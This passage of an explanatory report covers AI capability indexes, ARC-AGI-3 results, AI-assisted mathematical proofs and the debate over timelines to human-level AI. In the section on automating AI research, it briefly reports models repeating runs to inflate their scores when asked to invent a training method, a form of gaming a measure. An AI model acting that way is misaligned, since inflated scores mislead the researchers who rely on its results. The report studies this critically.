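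Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number can capture a model's abilities, but they chose one for simplicity, and it predicts most benchmark scores fairly well. The exceptions show where companies have specialised. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse.

Indexes for separate subjects also show that a model with a higher overall score can be weaker in a particular subject. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. Someone choosing a programming tool by the overall index would have picked Astra, even though it scored lower on software engineering.

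The ECI can show how fast models are improving on earlier ones, but no score on it means a model is as capable as a person, which is a more serious limit for anyone interested in human-level intelligence. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that some benchmarks are trivial for humans and hard for AI, so no single order of difficulty can be right for both. It calls putting people on the same line as models "quite objectionable". The post tries measuring four abilities instead of the ECI's one.

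The index also has the faults of the tests it combines. Developers can train for particular benchmarks, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that the makers of open-weight models do so more aggressively. Epoch AI runs many tests itself and collects independent results, which limits cherry-picking by companies but does not stop them from training for the tests.

### Whether progress has sped up

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared four measures of progress: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, and two measures that Epoch built with the same kind of statistics as the ECI, one from several mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML.

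Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. In the formulas below, t is time and the other letters are numbers that the fit determines.

| Curve | Formula | What happens if it continues |
|---|---|---|
| One straight line | a + bt | Progress keeps the same speed |
| Two straight lines | a + bt, separately for reasoning models and the rest | Reasoning models progress at a steady speed of their own |
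| Line with at most one bend | a + bt, with a possible change of slope | Progress is steady after the bend |
| Line with a logarithmic term | a + t(b + c ln t) | Progress speeds up slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Speed rises by the same amount every year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p above 1 | Speed keeps rising, depending on p |
| Exponential | a + beᶜᵗ | Speed rises by the same percentage every year |
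| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | The measure becomes infinite at time t₀ |

A flexible curve can nearly always match past data better than a straight line, so a close fit is weak evidence for it. Epoch tested how well each curve predicted data that had not been used to fit it. For the ECI, it fitted the curves to results up to June 2024 and measured how far their predictions were from later models' results. It then added one more result, fitted the curves again, and repeated this up to the present. It mainly compared the curves by their average error over the six months following the fitted data. Epoch also checked whether removing a single model, or a block of a tenth of the data, would change which curve predicted best.

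Progress had clearly sped up on three of the measures: the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. The two straight lines predicted them best overall. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. This held whether Epoch counted only record-breaking models or all the main releases of the three largest developers.

The study does not establish how fast progress will be next. Several of the curves that keep getting steeper predicted almost as well as the two lines, and they imply very different rates of future progress. Fable 5.2's score is consistent with either a curve that is still steepening or one more jump followed by a return to the old speed. "Reasoning" is also a loose label for the cause. Within a few months, companies began to let models work longer on each answer, trained them more heavily by reinforcement learning, and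 had them write out their reasoning. The data cannot separate the effects of these changes.

Scores on WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted them best. Epoch suggests this is because models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. A lack of data might also explain the result, since the record includes only about a year of models from before reasoning training.

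Epoch warns that the three faster measures mostly cover programming and mathematics. These subjects are easy to train AI on because answers can be graded automatically. Progress on work that is harder to grade, such as legal strategy or music, may not have sped up. The three measures are also not fully independent. For example, FrontierMath results go into both the ECI and the mathematics index, so a large gain on FrontierMath raises both.

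### ARC-AGI-3 and learning without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games that come without instructions. Players have to work out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. The games therefore test how quickly a player learns something new, and they avoid anything that depends on language or specialist knowledge.

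ARC Prize measures efficiency by counting actions. It had about 500 members of the public play the games and took the median number of actions among those who finished each level. People could solve every game. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize says it had expected action efficiency to still distinguish people from AI even after AI learned to finish the games.

At first the models could hardly play the ARC-AGI-3 games, which Willison notes came out only in March 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that both models scored below 1%.

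| Model | Released | Score with the standard software |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 0.18% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% |

With different software, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. Both runs used games that ARC Prize does not publish in full, and the difference between them was what information the model could retain.

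OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the problem in July. After every move, the standard software threw away the model's private reasoning. It kept the past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. When the record grew past 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the oldest part of the record with a summary. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games then rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

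ARC Prize now reports results from both kinds of software. In the standard version, GPT-6 Astra can carry forward only the notes it writes. The other, the Provider Adapter, preserves its reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. This memory affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning the testers allowed. With the standard software, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on that amount. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7%.

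ARC Prize defends the standard version on the grounds that it treats every company's model alike and that a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. But people playing a game don't forget their plan after each move. OpenAI's customers normally get the version with memory, so 99.9% is the better guide to what they can expect on such tasks. The 62.7% is better for comparing models from different companies. It is also high by human standards, since OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

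Software can apparently raise a weaker model's score too. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, which got 30.2% under the official conditions. The company was testing its own product, so this is weaker evidence than ARC Prize's results. If the result holds up, part of the apparent leap between July and September came from better ways of running the models.

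Astra's efficiency surprised ARC Prize. With the adapter and the most reasoning, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It reduced each game to a compact set of rules, then used them to plan. In January, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) had concluded that the reasoning of leading models was still "fundamentally constrained to knowledge coverage", meaning they reasoned well only about what their training had covered. Astra's result eight months later made that conclusion hard to defend, at least for small games.

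Astra used actions efficiently, but it was expensive to run. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000. ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $13 per game attempted and $5 more for each game completed, so the same amount would have paid for over 1,000 human attempts.

ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is AGI, and it said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove this. Unlike office work, each game is small, has fixed rules and a definite goal, and always gives the same result when a player repeats an action in the same situation. ARC Prize is now considering tests of open-ended invention and of whether AI can improve itself.

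### Unsolved problems and how much people contributed

The answers to any test can leak into a model's training data unless the problems are still unsolved. Margondai and colleagues describe evidence of such a leak in SWE-bench, a programming benchmark. Given only the description of a bug, models named the faulty file far more often for projects in the benchmark than for other projects, which suggests that they had memorised part of the test.

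AI settled three famous problems in 2026, with very different amounts of human help.

The first was Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among a given number of points on a flat surface. Erdős thought that the number of such pairs could grow only slightly faster than the number of points. An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026). People contributed mainly by checking the proof.

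The amount of human help in the Navier–Stokes proof is in dispute. OpenAI's September proof shows that these equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), which is about 100 years of work for a single agent if they all ran throughout. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents carried out a human idea rather than having the idea themselves, though that is still remarkable.

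In November Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof, which needs no outside force. The work was a collaboration from the start, and Terence Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (November 2026) describes the proof as heavily AI-assisted.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was also a collaboration, between Levent Alpöge and Claude. Alpöge guided Claude's approach for much of the way, but Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. It was too long for anyone to read, but the Lean community certified it the next day. A 76,000-line version followed within the week.

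AI has also produced less famous results. Mathematicians had known for over a decade that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently reduced this bound to 240, and OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra then helped reduce it to 186. OpenAI also credits GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5.2, solved two open problems in black hole physics during testing.

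### What solved problems show about pace

These results rule out the idea that models can only repeat answers from their training data, but they do not show that every step was new. A proof can establish a new result by combining known methods, and a model trained on most of mathematics has an advantage in finding combinations that specialists missed.

Progress on unsolved problems is harder to measure as a speed. The Riemann hypothesis had been open for 167 years, but nobody could know how much work it needed until someone settled it. A problem is also either solved or not, with no partial score, so there is no curve to extend. The best evidence of pace is the sequence of events. In July 2025, the best model failed 95% of FrontierMath's hardest problems, which have known answers. Sixteen months later, AI had helped to settle two of the most famous open questions in mathematics.

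Companies announce the problems their models solve and seldom the ones they fail to solve, which makes the record look better than it is. Someone who sees three successes cannot tell whether the models tried five problems or five thousand. If researchers fixed a list of open problems in advance and recorded every attempt, people could track the success rate over time.

A result of this kind can also come from spending more on computing, without any improvement in what a single agent can do for the price of a normal task. A company that wants to solve a famous problem can run thousands of agents for days, while a customer with an ordinary question will pay for one.

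The proofs are narrower evidence of generality than their fame suggests. They come from mathematics, where computers can check the answers and where Epoch AI found that progress had sped up. The black-hole results are physics, but theoretical physics is also largely mathematical.

The achievements also came from several systems. The AGI Society points out that the internal model behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof was more capable than GPT-6 Astra. Customers who bought access to Astra that month therefore did not get the model that found the proof.

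## Arguments that human-level intelligence is distant, and the replies

Some industry leaders think human-level AI is already here. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was not unreasonable to feel that "we are now in the AGI era". A few days later Jensen Huang, CEO of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". Other experts think human-level AI is many years away, or that language models will never reach it, and they give seven main reasons.

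### The claim that AGI has arrived

Brockman qualified the claim. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, as it once had in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He was more direct in an interview that the AGI Society quotes: "For me personally, I do think we're there."

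Both men have a commercial interest in the claim, since OpenAI sells Astra and Nvidia is one of OpenAI's main partners. Yet OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

Since neither Brockman nor Huang gave a definition, the AGI Society compared Astra with tests researchers have proposed over the decades. Astra's results were excellent in mathematics and middling on some benchmarks for agents, such as 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench. But nobody had tried Astra on several of the proposed tests. For Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a machine and a person and has to tell which is which, the AGI Society had only results from earlier GPT models. Another older test, making coffee in a stranger's kitchen,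 requires a robot. So for much of the list, there isn't enough evidence to tell whether Astra would pass or fail.

Two Australian specialists told *Information Age* that they did not accept the claim. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales said he was confident that people could find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot, though he did not name one. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney argued that the definition of AGI is too unstable to judge Astra against. If she is right, nobody can show that Astra falls short of AGI either.

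In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick (2026), a professor of entrepreneurship, defines an AGI as an AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. He tried Claude Fable 5.2 before its November release and concluded that it "almost" met this definition.

Mollick asked Fable to turn a small keyboard with light-up keys into a game console. He knew of no public instructions for this. Fable read the code of the programs that control the keyboard and wrote six working games on the first attempt. He also asked for a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter telling equipment sellers which parks and water projects local governments were planning. It read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to write the first issues, and estimated its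 own chance of success at 20–40%. Mollick would have been impressed by such a plan from a team of his students, but he stopped the experiment before Fable could try to run the business.

The weaknesses he found were mostly in taste and judgement. When he asked Fable for an enjoyable website about a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, the first version was accurate but joyless, and the next was a children's game with bells. Fable fixed each problem within minutes once he pointed it out, but never noticed one without being told. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, made a similar complaint about Astra. He told Musser that it only does what he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark.

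Mollick's "almost" also depends on his definition, which excludes physical work, dealing with people, and most whole jobs, since those usually involve both.

### Learning on the job

Employees learn much of what makes them useful after they start a job. An accountant, for example, learns which clients send receipts late. A language model does not normally change as it works, so it starts each new session with its original training and whatever notes its software supplies.

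Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, made one of the best-known arguments that human-level AI was not close. In June 2025, he wrote on his podcast's website that large companies were slow to use AI because language models lacked abilities that ordinary work requires, not because managers were "too stodgy". He had spent perhaps a hundred hours trying to build AI tools for his own show. A summary of his argument, *why i dont think agi is right around the corner*, lists the dates he would have bet on at even odds: 2028 for AI that can do taxes from start to finish as well as a competent manager, and 2032 for AI that learns white-collar work as easily as a person does.

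To see why this matters to an employer, suppose the host of a show can hire a new editor who needs 10 hours of coaching and then works alone, or use an AI that needs 15 minutes of the same corrections on every episode. After 40 episodes, both have taken 10 hours of the host's time, and from then on only the AI takes more.

Retraining the model on each day's work is not an easy solution, because new training can erase older abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Margondai and colleagues list this among the ways that models still differ from people.

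Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, replied in his newsletter Interconnects that this is "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". On this view, a model doesn't have to change if its software can store a person's documents and past feedback and supply the right parts at the right time. He expected better handling of this information in 2026, and something that feels like rapid adaptation in 2027. If the host in the example could write the 10 hours of coaching into a file, the AI would need no more of the host's time than the editor did, and every other copy of the AI could use the file too. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that once he works out how to make an AI do something, he doesn't have to work it out again.

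The ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games partly support Lambert, since Astra did much better when its software preserved its reasoning between moves. But a small game has a few fixed rules, while experienced employees know thousands of things about their workplace, many of which nobody has written down. METR found that AI's lack of such knowledge was one likely reason it slowed programmers down in early 2025.

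In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still agrees that today's models are worse than people at almost everything, and complains that a model that solves famous mathematics problems "can't be my video editor". But he has changed his conclusion, and now expects AI systems to take over AI research and find the missing way of learning themselves. He expects this to bring superintelligence by 2030, meaning AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field.

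### Learning from few examples

Children hear or read fewer than 100 million words by age thirteen. Margondai and colleagues estimate that language models train on 1,000 to 10,000 times as much, but that is too low for the newest models. A typical large model now trains on about 20 trillion tokens, or pieces of text roughly a word long, which is 200,000 times what a child gets. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn and reason better than people after reading far less.

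Critics suspect that models need so much text because they learn patterns that do not carry over well to new situations. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and has since left, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, have made versions of this argument for years.

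Chollet's tests used to be the best evidence that human-level intelligence is distant. In ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, a player sees a few examples of a visual pattern and has to apply the same rule to a new case. Margondai and colleagues report that people succeeded in 62% of 13,405 attempts and took a median of 2.2 minutes, while the best AI systems scored under 5% when the test came out. Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 then undermined this evidence. ARC Prize was clearly wrong to predict that people would remain more efficient even after AI learned to finish its games.

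Marcus saw the result as a partial vindication. He had argued for nearly a decade that AI would need explicit models of the world, made of symbols that stand for objects and rules (Marcus 2026, *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*). Astra builds something like this as it plays. In one game, it noted the length of each moving part and what each control did, then used those notes to plan. But if symbolic models were what AI lacked and Astra can now build them, human-level AI should be closer than Marcus had suggested.

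Marcus is still unsure how robust the ability is, and expects Astra to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. At the end of 2024, he and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, bet on whether AI could do ten difficult tasks by the end of 2027. The AGI Society notes that both men regard success on eight of them as strong evidence of generality. In September 2026, Marcus knew of no AI that had done any of them.

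The need for so much training data also matters less to a customer than it seems. The developer pays for training once and every copy of the model benefits, whereas each person has to go to school separately. Customers mainly need the trained model to learn new things quickly, and in Astra's games it learned very quickly. The argument about data still applies to subjects with little data, such as rare diseases, and to tasks unlike the games.

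### Whether text can teach a model about the world

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, says that training on text will never produce human-level AI. He supports this with a calculation, which IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), a Chinese news report, took from a recent interview. It compares the text used to train a large model with what a child has seen by the age of four:

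| | Amount | Rate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 20–30 trillion tokens | 3 bytes per token | 60–90 terabytes |
| Four-year-old | 16,000 waking hours | 2 megabytes per second through the optic nerves | 115 terabytes |

LeCun rounds both totals to about 100 terabytes. He says the text is nearly everything publicly available on the internet, and that a small child has taken in as much data through sight alone. He concludes that text covers only a narrow part of what people know and leaves out most of what they understand about objects, space, and cause and effect.

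The amounts are roughly right, but the comparison proves little. What a child sees hardly changes from one second to the next, so most of those 115 terabytes repeat what came just before, while text is much less repetitive. Children born blind receive none of this visual data, and they still learn to reason, talk and understand the physical world.

The calculation also weakens the previous argument. If sight counts as training data, a child has received about as much as a language model, so people may not be such efficient learners. The two arguments are compatible if children need few words because they have already learned so much from looking and touching, but then the figure of 200,000 times as many words is not a fair comparison.

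Developers now train leading models on images and often video as well as text. LeCun told a meeting in Seoul in October 2026 that models learn well from all three but still lack a reliable grasp of physical cause and effect, according to 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型，失控风险可通过工程技术控制* (2026). That claim is about how models learn, which the calculation does not address.

In a 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, LeCun made a specific prediction of this kind, that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, chatbots were correctly answering questions about such situations. They may not have understood tables deeply, but LeCun had said that text could not teach them even that the object would move.

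He is now trying to build an alternative. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, writes that he left Meta after 12 years and raised a reported $1 billion for a company called AMI Labs. It develops world models, which predict how a situation will change if the system takes a particular action. A robot with a good world model could compare several ways of picking up a glass before it moves. Nam (2026), in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, identifies the company's method as Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture. A system of this kind predicts a compact description of the next moment in a video instead of every pixel. For instance, it might predict that the glass will fall and break, but not where each splinter will land.

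At the same meeting in Seoul, LeCun said that current AI only reproduces the knowledge people have accumulated, except in mathematics and software development (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). AI research consists largely of mathematics and software, so this exception covers much of the work that Patel expects AI to take over.

### Robots and hands-on work

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec noticed that it was fairly easy to make computers play board games well and very hard to make them see and move as well as a one-year-old. The usual explanation of Moravec's paradox is that the skills that feel easy to people are actually the more difficult ones. Sight and movement feel effortless because they evolved over hundreds of millions of years, unlike algebra, which is recent and feels hard.

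LeCun points out that AI can prove theorems and pass professional exams, while robots struggle with chores that a ten-year-old can do without training. According to Margondai and colleagues, Stanford University's 2026 *AI Index* found that robots succeeded at only 12% of real household tasks.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that created the Roomba vacuum cleaner, has argued that the main obstacle is touch. In a 2025 essay he criticised companies that hope to teach humanoid robots to use their hands by showing them videos of people at work. A video shows where the fingers go, but not how hard they press or when something starts to slip. Language models learned from trillions of words on the internet, but nobody has a comparable record of what hands feel.

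Specialised research robots do better than the household figure of 12% suggests. 김 (2026) reports in *얀 르쿤의 AMI랩스, 로봇에 '미래 예측 능력' 심는다* that Quentin Garrido of AMI Labs, at an event in Seoul in October, proposed joining a world model to a faster system that chooses the robot's movements. Garrido also described research in which robots succeeded at 70% of their tasks. The tasks were different, so the two figures do not show progress from 12% to 70%. Even 70% is low for a household robot, because a robot that does each chore correctly 70% of the time will complete five in a row without a mistake only 17% of the time.

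The best counterexample is Waymo, whose driverless cars are robots. They have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, in ordinary traffic where people behave unpredictably. But the company spent eleven years on this one task before it opened a public service, and a car mostly has to avoid touching things, whereas a household robot has to handle them.

Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who is more cautious about timing than many of his colleagues, expects quick progress on simple chores. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he predicts that during 2027 AI will be able to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. AI experts surveyed in 2016 were too optimistic when they expected AI to fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee within about six years.

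How much this delays human-level intelligence depends on the definition. Most definitions count only non-physical work, so an AI could meet them without being able to wash a cup. The lag matters more for the economy, because AI without good robots can't replace nurses, plumbers or cooks.

### Skill where answers are easy to check

AI has improved fastest at work that a computer can grade, such as programming and mathematics. Most work can't be graded this way, so rapid progress on benchmarks may be a poor guide to when AI will match people at everything else. Marcus expects Astra, like other recent models, to do best where answers can be checked automatically. The philosopher Toby Ord sees the same limit within mathematics. He writes, as quoted in Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, that there is "very little evidence" that AI can ask powerful questions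 or open up new fields.

Evidence from late 2026 mostly supports this. When METR added tasks that depend on judgement to its tests in November, models did worse on them, and Mollick's complaints about Fable were about taste. Researchers have few good ways to measure the gap between tidy and messy work. The podcaster Rob Wiblin describes some of the odder attempts, including simulated vending-machine businesses and a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. He considers this gap one of the four biggest open questions in forecasting AGI.

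Patel accepts that progress is uneven and draws the opposite conclusion. His argument runs as follows:

1. AI quickly becomes very good at well-defined problems with checkable answers. In mathematics it went from unreliable addition in 2023 to a Millennium Prize problem in 2026.
2. Much AI research consists of such problems. A researcher can measure how well a new model predicts text it has not seen, or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game.
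3. Better learning methods tend to work everywhere. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation, and it turned out to be good at writing and at generating images.
4. So AI that is good only at AI research would soon produce AI that is good at most things.

Patel adds that Ord's point matters less here than in mathematics. Mathematicians want understanding, so a long list of settled conjectures is worth little to them without new ideas, while AI companies just want methods that work. He also thinks many advances need persistence more than genius. He cites Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher who believes people could have invented the transformer two years earlier than 2017 by combining ideas already known.

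Some evidence suggests that AI research has sped up. Patel reports that METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of AI. By Anthropic's count, Claude "led" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who used AI most increased their use from about $1,000 to over $7,000 a day within one summer, though this doesn't measure what they achieved.

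Patel's forecast requires research to much more than double in speed. He expects AI that can do AI research to bring as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 (2020) and GPT-6 (2026), so research would have to go about six times as fast.

The second step is the weakest. Cindy Wu, a reader of Patel's essay, objected that someone has to define the measure before AI can improve it, and that a badly chosen measure invites cheating. Epoch AI saw this happen when it asked models to invent a training method and they repeated runs to inflate their scores. Patel replied that good measures of general ability already exist, and described one that would be hard to cheat on, which tests whether an AI that has read nothing written after 1700 can work out general relativity. That test would be fair, but it would give a researcher very little help in choosing between two experiments.

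Patel's other evidence also supports both sides. He and a student, Jerry Han, compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in basic training than better designs did. Most of the improvement came from filtering text and from generating artificial text, which AI researchers can do without being experts in other fields. This is encouraging for automation if AI can judge the quality of data, but if it can't, people will still have to.

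In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) agrees that research will speed up. He predicts that within a few years models will be superhuman at the engineering needed to run huge numbers of AI chips together. He thinks this will make experiments much easier but won't make the resulting models very different in kind. Good ideas would then become the scarce resource, and Epoch's models lacked them when they tried to design research.

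### Money, chips and electricity

Much of AI's progress has come from spending more on computing, and spending cannot keep multiplying. In 2025 Patel argued that growth in training computation could not continue beyond this decade, after which progress would have to come mostly from better methods. Marcus cites a report that Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models cost $10 billion to develop. To illustrate, if the cost of a new generation tripled every year, it would reach $810 billion in 2030, or about 2.7% of current American output, and about a quarter two years later. The supply of chips and electricity also limits growth, because chip factories and power stations take years to build.

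This argument supports a slowdown around 2030 better than it supports a long wait for human-level AI. If human-level AI needs only a few more years of growth, it will arrive before the limit can prevent it, but if it needs ten, progress will become much slower before then. People who accept the same limit can therefore disagree about whether human-level AI is near.

Marcus thinks the money is already running out. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (13 November 2026), he notes that Nvidia's shares had fallen 29% in six months, Oracle's 35% and those of the data-centre company CoreWeave 54%. He expects AI companies to struggle without investors willing to cover their losses. He based part of his argument on Huang's departure as CEO of Nvidia, since a more cautious successor might have stopped financing customers. Nvidia reinstated Huang ten days later, as NPR reported in *Trump claims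 credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia*.

Marcus has been making this argument since August 2023, and his record is mixed. He correctly expected that OpenAI would lose its clear lead, that competition would force prices down and that profits would be hard to find, but he admits that high valuations lasted much longer than he expected. Share prices have fallen before without the technology getting worse, and today's models would still exist after a crash.

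The best reply to the resource argument is that AI needs less and less computing to reach a given level of performance, and the price of that performance is falling about 13-fold a year. Customers benefit most from this. Developers have so far spent the savings on larger and more capable models, and some of the efficiency gains came from expensive experiments.

### The pace of institutions

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and expect its effects to take decades. They distinguish between new AI methods, useful products built with them, and the slow changes in habits, laws and organisations that let people benefit. Even if methods improve very quickly, hospitals still have to test a product, regulators have to approve it, and firms have to reorganise their work around it.

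The economic figures for 2026 fit this view. Most firms that use AI use it in only a few functions, and few executives have seen an effect on productivity. Waymo's difficulties on freeways also show that a regulator can stop a working technology from spreading until its makers fix a fault.

However, people have taken up generative AI quickly. Margondai and colleagues cite a survey in which 39.4% of American adults aged 18 to 64 had used it within two years of ChatGPT's release, nearly twice the share who had a personal computer three years after PCs went on sale. Once agents became good enough, programmers changed how they work within about a year. Institutions seem to slow AI most where mistakes are dangerous or the law requires approval, and much less where a worker can simply start using it.

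Patel's 2025 objection still has some force. If firms use AI little because it can't do the work, slow adoption is evidence of AI's limits rather than of firms' slowness to change. A firm can hire a person without first redesigning itself, because the new employee adapts to the firm. An AI that could learn a job in the same way might spread much faster than electricity did, so the comparison with older technologies may hold only until AI becomes much more like a person.

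Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy slowly, which could be true even if human-level AI existed tomorrow. People often quote their argument as if it were about how soon AI will be as capable as people.

### A wrong method or a long wait

Some of these arguments are meant to show that present methods will never reach human-level intelligence, and others only that reaching it will take a long time. People often treat these two conclusions as the same, but either can be true without the other.

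| Argument | What it implies if true | How its predictions have done |
|---|---|---|
| No learning on the job | Present methods are not enough | Patel's dates of 2028 and 2032 are still open, though he has since changed his mind |
| Too much data, poor with the unfamiliar | Present methods are not enough | ARC Prize's expectation about efficiency failed; Marcus and Brundage's bet runs to the end of 2027 |
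| Text gives no model of the world | Present methods are not enough | LeCun's example of the table failed; "never from text alone" is hard to test, because leading models also use images |
| Hands-on work lags | A long wait, if physical work counts | Held so far |
| Gains where answers are checkable | A long wait for other work, unless AI research is checkable enough | Held so far |
| Money, chips and electricity | Slower progress from about 2030 | Marcus expected valuations to fall sooner; the main limit is not yet testable |
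| Slow institutions | Slow effects, whatever AI can do | Held for productivity, but not for how fast individuals take up AI; "decades" cannot be tested yet |

The arguments that present methods are not enough have the worse record, mostly because their supporters predicted that models would fail at particular tasks, and some of those predictions were wrong. This does not refute the arguments, because a critic who picks the wrong example may still have found a real weakness. A model can pass Chollet's test, for instance, and still be unable to learn an editor's job.

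Even if the arguments against present methods are correct, they don't establish when human-level intelligence will arrive. If language models need a new way of learning, someone might find it next year or in thirty years, and thousands of well-paid researchers are looking. LeCun left Meta to build a different kind of AI because he thinks it can work. Sutskever said in the same interview that AI was moving from an age of scaling to an "age of research", which implies that an idea is missing but not that finding it will take long.

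Human-level intelligence could also be far off even if it requires no new ideas. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, said in October 2025 that AGI was still a decade away. He called the remaining problems "tractable" but difficult. He thought ordinary engineering would solve them, though a lot of that work remained.

Erdil expects a long wait but is quite uncertain. His median date for the automation of all work is 2040, yet he gives about a 20% chance that rapid self-improvement will make AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who expects superintelligence in 2027, puts that chance above 50%. After they debated the question in November, both thought even Erdil's estimate was high enough that governments should prepare.

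## What experts and forecasting models predict

Forecasts from 2026 put human-level AI anywhere from 2027 to the second half of the century. Some of this spread is real disagreement, but some exists because forecasters are predicting different events. One may be predicting AI that outperforms professionals in every office job, while another is predicting AI that takes over AI research. Others may predict "AGI" without defining it.

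### Surveys and panels

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel uses the strict definition of AGI from the first section, which requires AI to outperform excellent professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a limited cost. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts, superforecasters (people with outstanding records of predicting world events) and members of the public about AGI under this definition. The experts include scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists.

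The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never recognises AGI this century. With that included, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The overall chance is 20% by 2039 and reaches 50% in about 2057. These figures are rough because they combine the medians of separate answers.

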